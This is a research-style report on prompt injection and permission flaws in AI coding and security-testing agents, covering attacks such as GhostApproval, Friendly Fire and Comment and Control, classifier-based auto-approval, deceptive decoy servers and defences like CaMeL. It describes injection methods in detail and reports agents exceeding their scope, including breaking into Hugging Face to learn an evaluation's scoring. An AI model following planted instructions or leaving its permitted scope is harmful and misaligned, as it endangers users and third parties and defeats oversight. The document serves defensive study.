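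The model and the harness failed separately. The model treated a stranger's readme as a reasonable request, in at least some cases after identifying the real target. Claude Code's reasoning identified the supposed settings file as a configuration file for the command shell, but the approval prompt mentioned only the settings file. Augment's agent also identified the real file, then wrote to it without requesting approval. The harness checked and displayed the file name it received without checking where the link led. Engineers can fix the harness's mistake completely, because any program can look up a link's target through the operating system, and the fix doesn't depend on the model detecting the problem.

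Anthropic rejected the report in February, saying "This falls outside our current threat model," because the user had confirmed that they trusted the directory and had then explicitly approved the edit. Wiz replies that informed consent requires accurate information, so a user who approves a change to one file hasn't agreed to a change to another.

Wiz has the better argument, because the approval prompt would have no purpose if trusting a folder meant accepting every later edit. Anthropic keeps the prompt because an agent in a trusted project can still be led to do something the user doesn't want, and the prompt can't help with that unless it names the right file. Wiz is less convincing when it says that a majority of the vendors chose to fix the problem, since only three of the six had done so when it published.

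The two companies' accounts of Claude Code are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic told Wiz that its own security work had led it to add a warning about symbolic links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. But Wiz lists a later release, version 2.1.42, as affected, and says that versions from 2.1.173 show the warning. The early warning may not have covered the kind of edit Wiz tested.

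At least one other team, Adversa AI, found the pattern independently. In May, it had described an attack it called SymJack, in which approval prompts named the wrong file. The Hacker News lists GitHub Copilot and Grok Build among the affected agents. Adversa AI later described another misleading prompt, in which Cursor asked the user to approve a new tool server while part of the command it would run had scrolled out of view. The Hacker News found no sign of anyone using GhostApproval in a real attack.

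### How carefully people read the prompts

Wiz and Adversa AI both want permission prompts to be more accurate, but accuracy helps only if users read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some prompts closely. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they think it is unsafe.

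A better test is to show people a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so adding human approval to the classifier would have stopped very few more.

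Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic attributes the decline to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many requests. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why about five in six testers approved the command early on. Some may have brought a habit of approving requests from their own work. Others may have been less careful because the code wasn't theirs and nothing they owned was at risk. If so, the study understates how well developers protect their own machines, but only a very large effect of this kind would bring 13.6% near 89%.

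According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts turned off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Automatic approval gives these users a check where they previously had none.

These figures also weaken Anthropic's answer to Wiz. In February the company relied on the user's explicit confirmation of a prompt. By August it had published evidence that most people will confirm a plainly dangerous one. A vendor can consistently hold users responsible for what they confirm and still try to protect them from the consequences, but their confirmation is poor evidence that they understood the risk.

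### What an automatic reviewer sees

An automatic approval mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also allows edits inside the project, because developers can review those in the version history. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier, which is a language model. A quick first pass gives only a yes or no and tends towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a second pass reasons about the same material before deciding. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

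The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier towards approving a bad action. It also removes tool results, because hostile text usually arrives in them. Suppose text in a bug report causes the agent to upload the web shop's settings file to an outside server. The classifier receives a request to fix a failing test, followed by an upload to an unfamiliar address. It can detect that nobody asked for the upload, and the bug report can't influence it because the report's text was removed. A separate scanner reads the tool results and adds a warning to the agent's context when it detects a possible injection.

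Without the tool results, the classifier can't determine whether the name of a job the agent tries to delete came from a genuine search or a hostile page. The exemption for edits leaves a larger gap. If a bug report leads the agent to loosen the shop's login check, the harness makes the change without calling the classifier, because it is an ordinary edit inside the project.

Anthropic, two companies it worked with (Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs), and outside researchers have tested auto mode. Their results range from complete success to mostly failure.

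| Test | Who ran it | Share of harmful actions or attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond its instructions | Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Apollo Research | 12%, then 7% after Anthropic's changes |
| 72 injection scenarios, ten attempts each | Trajectory Labs | 0% for each of three Claude models |
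| 128 ambiguous requests in running and deploying software | Independent researchers | 81% |

The 17% was measured on an earlier version of auto mode. It is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

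The 81% figure comes from a stress test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The test used deliberately ambiguous scenarios, and many of the risky changes were file edits that the classifier never received. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in daily use, but it confirms that exempting edits from the classifier matters.

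Trajectory Labs' finding of zero successful attacks in auto mode is limited evidence that the classifier works, because almost no attacks succeeded without it. With auto mode off and no other safeguard in its place, the average attack success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09%. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when Codex had full access and 5.83% in Auto-review mode, which suggests that the reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic commissioned the test, and notes that OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

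Willison agreed that auto mode was better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions, but wanted independent confirmation. He suggested that a malicious package could contain instructions for the agent to fetch a plausible-looking helper program before running the tests, and he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would catch that.

About three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack of broadly this kind on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Each step was reasonable on its own, which makes the attack difficult to catch for a classifier that judges one action at a time. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version succeeded in three of five runs, and two variants succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger warned that these samples were too small to establish a general success rate. Willison (2026)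 adds that in a few runs auto mode blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the harmful code. The Friendly Fire attack published by the AI Now Institute also relied on the automatic modes of Claude Code and Codex.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions supports auto mode less strongly than the tester study does. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also relied on a model to grade the harm.

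### Build pipelines, where nobody can answer

A build pipeline can't display a trust prompt. Adversa AI found that when Claude Code runs through Anthropic's official component for GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, it skips the prompt and enables the project's tool servers automatically. A stranger's pull request could therefore include a program that starts when the job runs and can read any credentials the job holds. In a test on its own repository, Adversa AI planted a fake secret and received it on a server outside GitHub within seconds. Anthropic's defence of the trust prompt doesn't apply here, because only the maintainer who set up the job agreed to anything, and they did so before the pull request existed.

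In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed Comment and Control, an attack that, unlike the previous one, did not bypass the model. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University and confirmed the attack on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. According to Guan's post, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), the agents read pull request titles and the text of bug reports as part of their task. Outsiders can write both. The attack put the API keys and access tokens of the project running the agent within reach.

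The attacker didn't need their own server to collect the stolen keys. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* explains that the agent could post them in a GitHub comment or commit, where the attacker could read them. Blocking connections to unknown addresses wouldn't have stopped this, because these agents have to post to GitHub to do their work.

Both the model and the harness failed. The model showed poor judgement by following an instruction in a title. According to the cloud company Tenki, the harness in Anthropic's tool put the title into the prompt without sanitising it and started Claude Code with no restriction on which tools it could use. The lack of restrictions was probably the more serious fault, because a code-review agent mostly needs only read access.

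All three vendors paid Guan bug bounties, according to VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, but none assigned a CVE identifier or published an advisory. Unlike Anthropic's replies to Wiz and Adversa AI, the payments suggest that the vendors accepted some responsibility. But without an advisory, a maintainer who had installed one of these agents might never learn of the problem.

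Elad Meged of Novee Security found a related problem in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and demonstrated it at the Black Hat conference in August. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single bug report from an untrusted person could compromise an automated workflow, with consequences including stolen credentials and remote code execution. Witts (2026) attributes the attacks in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* to trust decisions written into the agents' code, which puts at least part of the fault in the harness.

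Meged took secrets from the vendors' own repositories, where the agents were running in their default configurations. Since those defaults left even the vendors exposed, blaming ordinary maintainers for accepting them is much harder to justify than telling developers not to trust a suspicious folder.

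## Whether security-testing agents are more exposed than coding agents

A coding agent asked to fix a discount in an online shop's code mostly reads text from people who want the shop to work, and hostile bug reports are the exception. A security-testing agent often gets its task because someone already distrusts the code or the server. T Y and Nath therefore treat the target of a penetration test as an untrusted source of information. They think the most realistic attacker can't tamper with the model but controls what the agent reads, such as a server's replies or a project's documentation.

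Security testing also makes suspicious behaviour routine. If a coding agent scans a network or decodes a hidden command while fixing a discount bug, something has probably gone wrong, and a monitor could reasonably stop it. A penetration-testing agent may do both as part of its normal work. T Y and Nath call this problem "policy proximity", meaning that an authorised command and an unauthorised one can be almost identical. For example, the commands to scan the client's server and a neighbouring company's server might differ by one digit in an address.

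These differences come from the task, not the product, since Claude Code and Codex can do both kinds of work. Permissions also matter, because a code-review agent with read-only access can do less harm than a coding agent with a shell, even if every file the review agent reads is malicious.

### Older tools that open hostile files

Security software has always had to open hostile material. In 2017 Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich of Google's Project Zero found that an attacker could take over a Windows computer just by getting Microsoft's antivirus engine to scan a malicious file. The engine's interpreter for evaluating suspicious JavaScript had a memory bug, and the engine ran with the highest system privileges and no sandbox. An attacker could email the file and didn't need the recipient to open it. Microsoft fixed the bug within days and gave the engine a sandbox the following year.

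Researchers have also fooled security software without exploiting a bug of this kind. In 2019, a team at Skylight Cyber added text from a popular game to known malware, and Cylance's antivirus product, which used machine learning to judge files, rated most of the altered files as harmless.

So security tools were exposed to hostile files, and misjudged them, before agents existed. But a hostile file could only make Cylance's classifier return the wrong verdict. It couldn't make the classifier do anything else, such as open a network connection. An agent that misjudges a file may go on to run it or take other actions suggested in it.

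### A web server that hijacks its tester

CAI, short for Cybersecurity AI, is an open-source framework for penetration testing made by Alias Robotics. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) describe how a web server could take control of CAI. Rynning had discovered the weakness and reported it to Alias Robotics, where Mayoral-Vilches works.

In the main demonstration, the agent first checked what kind of server it had reached and got a normal response. It then fetched the page, which contained an encoded command and a notice presenting the command as a vulnerability. The agent reported finding a vulnerability, decoded the command to see what it did, and prepared to run it. Running the command would have given the server's owner control of the tester's machine less than 20 seconds after the agent first contacted the server.

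The researchers intercepted the command before it ran, so the demonstration shows that the agent tried to run it, but not that the takeover would have worked. In a second example, they let the exchange finish and published the request in which the agent sent its machine's stored settings, including an API key, to the hostile server.

The agent's task made this attack easier. A coding agent that came across an encoded command in a web page would have little reason to decode it. The CAI agent was looking for weaknesses and had instructions to exploit them where possible, so the attacker only had to supply something that looked like a weakness.

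CAI already put labels around server replies marking the contents as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the labels backfired because the model treated them as a sign that the contents were trustworthy. That is possible, but they report no comparison with unlabelled replies.

The researchers tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each. Their headline success rate of 100% means that every variant worked at least once. The attack succeeded in 128 of 140 attempts (91.4%), with rates ranging from 100% for direct commands to 70% for instructions hidden in comments. The researchers describe the tested systems as unprotected in the results table, but say elsewhere that CAI's existing guardrails were active.

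The makers then added a defence with four layers:

- a container that separates the agent's work from the tester's own machine;
- a filter that looks for injection patterns in web replies and labels the remaining text as data;
- a block on saving scripts that decode and run hidden commands;
- checks on the agent's inputs and outputs, using both fixed patterns and a model.

With this defence in place, none of 140 attempts succeeded. Taken alone, that would put the true success rate below about 2%, at 95% confidence. But the attempts used the same 14 variants that the defence's makers had studied, and one filter searches for a phrase from the original attacks. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning describe no adaptive attack, so the result is little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who words the notice differently.

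The defence added an average delay of 12.3 milliseconds, which is too short for a call to a large language model, so the fixed patterns presumably handled most inputs. The researchers claim that the defence wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless inputs, but they don't describe the inputs they tested. They concede that the defence is fragile and that any new ability in the model could create a way around it.

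### A different trap for CAI

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, October 2026) comes closer to the missing test. It set eight penetration-testing agents against a web application that had a real SQL injection flaw and a separate decoy address. At the decoy, a language model tailored its replies to what each agent had already tried. If an agent kept probing, the replies began to suggest that it needed an API key for privileged access, and the only key the agent could reach was its own.

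Each agent ran three times with each of two models. The table shows how often it handed over its key.

| Agent | Models | Runs in which the key leaked | Wang and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro | 5 of 6 | The request looked like part of an exploit |
| PentestAgent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro | 4 of 6 | The same |
| Strix | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro | 0 of 6 | Its tools run in a sandbox that can't reach the key |
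| pentest-ai and PentAGI | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro | 0 of 12 | None given |
| AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT | Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 18 | The models recognised the trap and refused |

CAI leaked its key even though it explicitly instructs the model to inspect replies for malicious content. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the 2025 guardrails were on, so the result doesn't prove that the four layers failed. But this kind of request would be hard for a pattern filter to catch, because web applications often ask for keys and testers often have to supply them.

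The Claude models refused every time, but no agent ran with both Claude and DeepSeek models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the product. The product does matter in some cases, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave up the key in all three runs inside CAI but in none of the three inside PentAGI. Strix has the most dependable protection, because the key would have stayed out of reach even if the model had fully believed the decoy.

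### Friendly Fire

The CAI and AgentTrap experiments used a live server that could respond to the agent. Friendly Fire, which Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute published on 8 July 2026, needed only files.

The researchers added a malicious program to a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library for looking up geographic locations. They also added a script that mentioned well-known code-checking tools but launched the program, and a harmless source file that appeared to be the program's source code. A short passage in the readme recommended running the script before contributing to the project. Then they asked the agent to test the library's security.

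Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in auto-review mode read the readme, inspected the script, decided it was safe and relevant, and ran it. This gave the attacker remote code execution without an approval prompt. The attack used no plugin, tool server or settings file. A version that used the project's instruction file also worked.

Milanov and Khlaaf designed the files for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they added the harmless source file because they expected Claude Code to examine the program before running it. The same files, unchanged, also worked on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and even on another company's model and harness, GPT-5.5 in Codex.

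In some runs, the models noticed a problem and ran the program anyway. Sonnet 5 recognised that the program and its supposed source didn't belong to the published version of geopy, and Opus 4.8 recognised that the program didn't match the source. Better detection alone wouldn't have helped in those runs, because the models had the relevant evidence and didn't act on it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Prinos and colleagues that found similar behaviour in attacking agents, which kept acting on traps they said they had recognised.

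Friendly Fire reports no success rate. Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", which could mean that it nearly always works or that it works only often enough to record a demonstration. They also acknowledge that results vary between runs. The experiment shows that the attack can work on four models that were recent in July, and that it transfers, but nobody can use it to estimate the risk of a single review.

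The wording of the request also matters. AI Now describes the agents as merely reviewing code, but "security testing" can reasonably include running a project's own security checks. A request to read the files and report problems would have given the agents less reason to run anything, but Milanov and Khlaaf don't report trying such a request.

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, neither found any. In a sense there was little to find, because the readme made the kind of recommendation that honest projects make. As with the poisoned skills in SkillJect, the harm came from the program behind the recommendation.

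A coding agent could be tricked by the same files while setting up a project, as in Mozilla's demonstration with the package that failed on first use. But geopy's own code never called the malicious program, so a developer who used the library without a security review would not have run it. An attacker able to change the library could have put malicious code in geopy's own code instead, but conventional scanners are more likely to check code that runs.

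### Weaknesses that come with the model and weaknesses that come with the agent

T Y and Nath's survey divides attacks on penetration-testing agents into six categories. Three are inherited from the agent's language model: poisoned training data, interference with later training, and attacks on a running model, which include prompt injection. The other three are emergent and appear only when engineers add memory, communication between agents, or tools.

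The division helps determine who can fix what. The maker of a penetration-testing agent that runs on a commercial model can't inspect the model's training data, but can decide whether the agent remembers a hostile server's reply and whether its tools can reach an API key. In a system of several agents, the maker can also decide whether the agent that launches exploits follows instructions from the agent that scans servers. If agents follow each other's instructions, one hijacked agent could redirect others that never contact the hostile server.

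Prompt injection exploits a weakness inherited from the language model, but most of the damage depends on the agent's tools. A chatbot and CAI can both mistake a web page for an instruction, but the chatbot will usually produce only a bad answer. The survey is inconsistent about where to place this risk, assigning attacks on a running model to the boundary around the model in one passage and to the boundary around the context in another.

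T Y and Nath also rate the exposure of 20 frameworks in each category. They rate 15 as highly exposed to attacks on the running model and 13 as highly exposed to attacks through tools. CAI is one of two frameworks rated high in all six categories, because it supports many models, several cooperating agents and outside tool servers. PentestGPT is rated only medium for tools, because a person checks its commands.

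The survey's ratings are based on published descriptions of each design, not on attacks, and they can become outdated when an agent's model changes. The survey rates PentestGPT's exposure to prompt injection as high, based on older GPT-4 models. In Wang and colleagues' test, PentestGPT ran on Claude models and never leaked its key.

None of the emergent weaknesses is unique to security work, since coding agents also have tools and often have memory. A direct comparison would require running the same attacks on the same model in both jobs, which apparently no one has done. Fu and colleagues' hostile error messages redirected Claude Code in more than half of trials during ordinary programming, whereas the AgentTrap decoy never got a key from Claude Code during a penetration test. The two experiments used different attacks and different generations of Claude, so they can't show which job is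 more dangerous. The argument that security-testing agents are more exposed is therefore based on how often they meet an adversary and how much suspicious activity their task permits, not on evidence that they are easier to fool.

### Servers that fight back with injection

If a hostile server can hijack a tester's agent, defenders can use the same method to hijack a criminal's agent. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes the attacking agent as an attack surface for defenders, who can influence its decisions through the text it reads.

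*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a defence of this kind called Mantis, which adds decoy services with obvious weaknesses to a real server. When an agent exploits a decoy, Mantis inserts an instruction into the reply that a person viewing it wouldn't see. The researchers found that a message congratulating the agent on its progress and naming a next step, which fitted what the agent was already trying to do, worked better than one telling it to ignore its instructions.

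Mantis can use that next step passively or actively. The passive version sends the agent into a fake file system that generates new folders as long as the agent keeps exploring. Each listing can contain thousands of names, which fill the agent's context and raise the attacker's bill. The active version gets the agent to open its own machine to the defender.

The researchers tested three agents against three practice servers that were very easy to break into. Without Mantis, the agents usually succeeded in at least nine of ten runs. With Mantis, they succeeded in fewer than 3% of runs, and the defence achieved its aim in about 95%. The easy servers made this a demanding test for Mantis in one respect, because the agents could quickly break in instead of pursuing the decoy. But the agents used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the result dates from 2024.

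*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same people, reports that models and harnesses increasingly resist injected instructions, which suggests that the method is becoming less effective. The paper's new traps identify an agent's model and harness without injection. For example, a fake service might withhold access keys until the visitor writes a record explaining a proposed change. The agent writes one to get the keys, and its style helps to identify the model. The traps identified the correct model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time and, in a separate test, the correct harness from four candidates 92% of the time. Agents told to give a false name could still be identified by their writing.

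This lets the defender identify what is attacking, but doesn't stop the attack. AgentTrap, which was designed to stop attacks, had a modest effect. Agents exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs without a defence and in 38 of 48 with AgentTrap. CAI and PentestAgent accounted for six runs of that eight-run drop.

Other deceptions also work without injection. *Rouxii* (2026) describes a defence by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues that used false credentials and endless loops, mostly without injected instructions, and reportedly protected all eleven test servers. Attackers can adapt to these decoys. According to Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, the Rouxii agent correctly identified open-source decoy systems 97% of the time when its prompt listed their telltale signs, and 19% without the list. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies of deception include a comparison with an equally secure server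 without decoys, so some of the reported protection may come from ordinary security measures.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese used the active version of Mantis only in controlled experiments because breaking into an attacker's machine raises legal and ethical problems. Their test for hostile intent treats a visitor who exploits a decoy as malicious, but an authorised penetration tester's agent is also supposed to exploit the weaknesses it finds. Unless the tester and the defenders coordinate, a company could hijack an agent it had paid to test its own systems.

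### When an agent leaves its scope without an attacker

In some of the most serious incidents of 2026, agents exceeded their permitted scope while pursuing a task, without any outsider's text redirecting them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July, and that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured evaluations. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still behave this way, so resistance to prompt injection does not solve this problem. A hijacked tester usually endangers its own operator, whereas an agent that leaves its scope endangers people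 who never agreed to a test. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes one system that audits each recorded action and adds corrections to the agent's next prompt, but the model may not follow them. Limiting what an agent can reach helps with both hijacking and agents that leave their scope.

### Whether defenders should use these agents

Anthropic and OpenAI promote their agents for defensive work through programmes such as Project Glasswing, Patch the Planet and Daybreak. According to AI Now's report, Anthropic proposes that teams use Claude Code to search their own code and open-source libraries for vulnerabilities and draft fixes. OpenAI offers to help researchers with analysis, patches, testing and documentation. The companies argue that models able to find vulnerabilities will also help attackers, so defenders should use them to find and fix the flaws first.

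The AI Now Institute calls the claims about AI's offensive abilities unsubstantiated and says that a defensive agent gives attackers a new way in. In its summary of the research, it advises organisations not to use such agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure, and argues that changes to the models can't remove the flaw.

The first objection now looks weaker, because attackers evidently can use these systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days of the report's publication. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues also cite a criminal campaign driven by a DeepSeek model, as Palo Alto Networks learned from files the attacker had left exposed. These cases don't show whether defenders gain more from such systems than attackers do, and neither Friendly Fire nor the companies' proposals measure that.

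The second objection is much stronger, because Friendly Fire shows a review causing the harm it was meant to prevent. The danger is greatest where a company automatically sends every new version of a library to an agent for review. An attacker who compromises one popular library could then reach the machines of the companies that check their updates most diligently.

However, AI Now's recommendation goes beyond what its experiment showed. AI Now advises against giving untrusted data to an agent that can run code or reach sensitive systems, which follows from the result. It also advises against giving such data to any agent whose output informs security decisions. That would rule out nearly all security review, even by an agent that can only read. Hostile code might well mislead such an agent into reporting that a library is safe, but Friendly Fire didn't test this, and that mistake does the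 most damage when nobody checks the code in any other way.

The institute also doubts that sandboxes offer much protection. It cites two past vulnerabilities in Claude Code's sandbox and argues that an attacker who can run code inside it may be able to escape. Those flaws show that a sandbox can fail, but Milanov and Khlaaf didn't attempt an escape.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepts that models can't reliably tell text from instructions, and doubts that a model update will fix this. But he rejects the conclusion that this undermines defensive AI. He blames a common arrangement in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to stop it.

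The results support Mahammadli's diagnosis better than they support a general ban. When Microsoft's antivirus engine proved to be a way in for attackers, the company put the engine in a sandbox and kept scanning suspicious files. If a company reviewed the altered geopy on a disposable machine with no credentials and no route to its network, the agent might still run the malicious program, but the attacker would find little there besides the library. The agent's own API key would also need protection, and Strix keeps it where the tools can't reach it.

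## Whether known defences are enough

A parameterised query stops SQL injection whatever the user types. Some defences against prompt injection, such as training, warnings in the prompt and detectors, only make a model less likely to act on hostile text. Others accept that it may, and restrict what can happen next. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that only the second approach can offer a guarantee while agents depend on current models, and that agents restricted in this way can no longer do every kind of task.

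### Attackers who know the defence

Developers usually test a defence on a fixed set of attacks, as CAI's developers did when they recorded no successful attacks in 140 attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attack text revised for each one. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. In a typical automated attack, a language model proposed several texts, a program scored how close each came to the attack's goal, and the best ones became the basis for the next round. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition.

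Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time. These are the results for some of those aimed at prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Scan text for injections | Above 90% |
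| PIGuard | Scans text for injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively broke every scenario.

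Maloyan and Namiot cite this study as the source for their table of six detectors, but the numbers don't match. They list PIGuard at 89% and Model Armor at 78%, and two of their six detectors aren't among the 12 defences.

The attackers in the study had plenty of computing power and, when they attacked a detector, could see its confidence score. A stranger filing a bug report would lack these advantages. The rates therefore show what a determined attacker can achieve rather than what a typical one will. They also come from models that were current in 2025.

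A follow-up, *AutoDojo* (2026), generated new attacks against a more recent model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, protected by PIGuard. The fixed attacks never succeeded, while the new ones succeeded 8.2% of the time. That is far below the earlier 71%, but the two tests used different attackers as well as different models. Even without any attack, PIGuard reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

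*AutoDojo* also found that attacks succeeded more often when users left more decisions to the agent. On banking tasks with an older, unprotected model, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the request specified everything. A coding request such as "Fix the failing test" leaves almost everything open, and few developers would want to spell out each step.

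### Why a low rate is not a boundary

Suppose a hostile bug report has a probability p of hijacking an agent, and an attacker makes n independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, if attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 500 of them has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰).

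Real attempts are rarely independent, as the benchmark results for Opus 4.5 suggested. The 0.5% could be an average of a 10% chance in one situation out of twenty and no chance in the others. An attacker who tried 500 times in a single situation would then succeed only if that situation was vulnerable, so the overall chance would be about 5%.

If an attacker puts malicious instructions in a popular package and 500 agents read them, an average success rate of 0.5% means an expected 2.5 hijacked agents (500 × 0.005), whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are correlated, for example because many of the developers use the same model, most such attacks may hijack no agents and a few may hijack dozens.

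The assumption of independence also fails in ways that help attackers. An attacker who learns from each failure raises p over time. Defences used in sequence can also miss the same attacks. Two detectors that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss only 0.25% if their errors were independent, but text that fools one model often fools another, as the Friendly Fire files did. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of several detectors.

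In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the remaining 1%. This is right when a filter is the only protection for a developer's cloud keys, but a filter that stops 99% of attacks is still worth having where a successful injection could do little harm.

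### Separating instructions from data inside the model

Some researchers have tried to train the model itself to separate instructions from data. StruQ puts the request and the data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the request. According to Maloyan and Namiot, attacks on it succeeded less than 2% of the time. But when Nasr and colleagues tested an attacker that could write only in the data channel, it made the model output a chosen phrase in every case. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which also relies on training, rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% when the attacker could adapt.

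Most of the texts that beat these trained defences imitated a system prompt. This is what we would expect from Ye and colleagues' experiments, in which models judged who was speaking mainly by style. Training a model to respect a marked channel gives it only a tendency to do so, which a convincing enough imitation can outweigh.

These failures don't prove that a model can never have two channels, because Nasr and colleagues did not test ASIDE or instructional segment embedding, the two designs mentioned earlier. They explain the failures by comparison with image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also produced little lasting resistance. Searching for new attacks during training worked better, although the models resisted only the kinds of attack the search covered. OpenAI's training against its automated attacker, GPT-Red, may be of this type. It seems to have made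 successful attacks rarer but not eliminated them.

### CaMeL: a plan that hostile text cannot change

Defences in the second group follow a principle that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state strictly: once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. One way to achieve this is the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name, as in "display summary 1", without seeing their contents.

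The pattern has a gap. If the quarantined model looks up an email address in a document, hostile text in the document can make it return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the message there. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison explains CaMeL using a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

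1. The privileged model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches labels to it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes two kinds of label: the sources of a piece of data and the people allowed to read it.
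3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address.
4. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, it sends the message. If not, it can ask the user.

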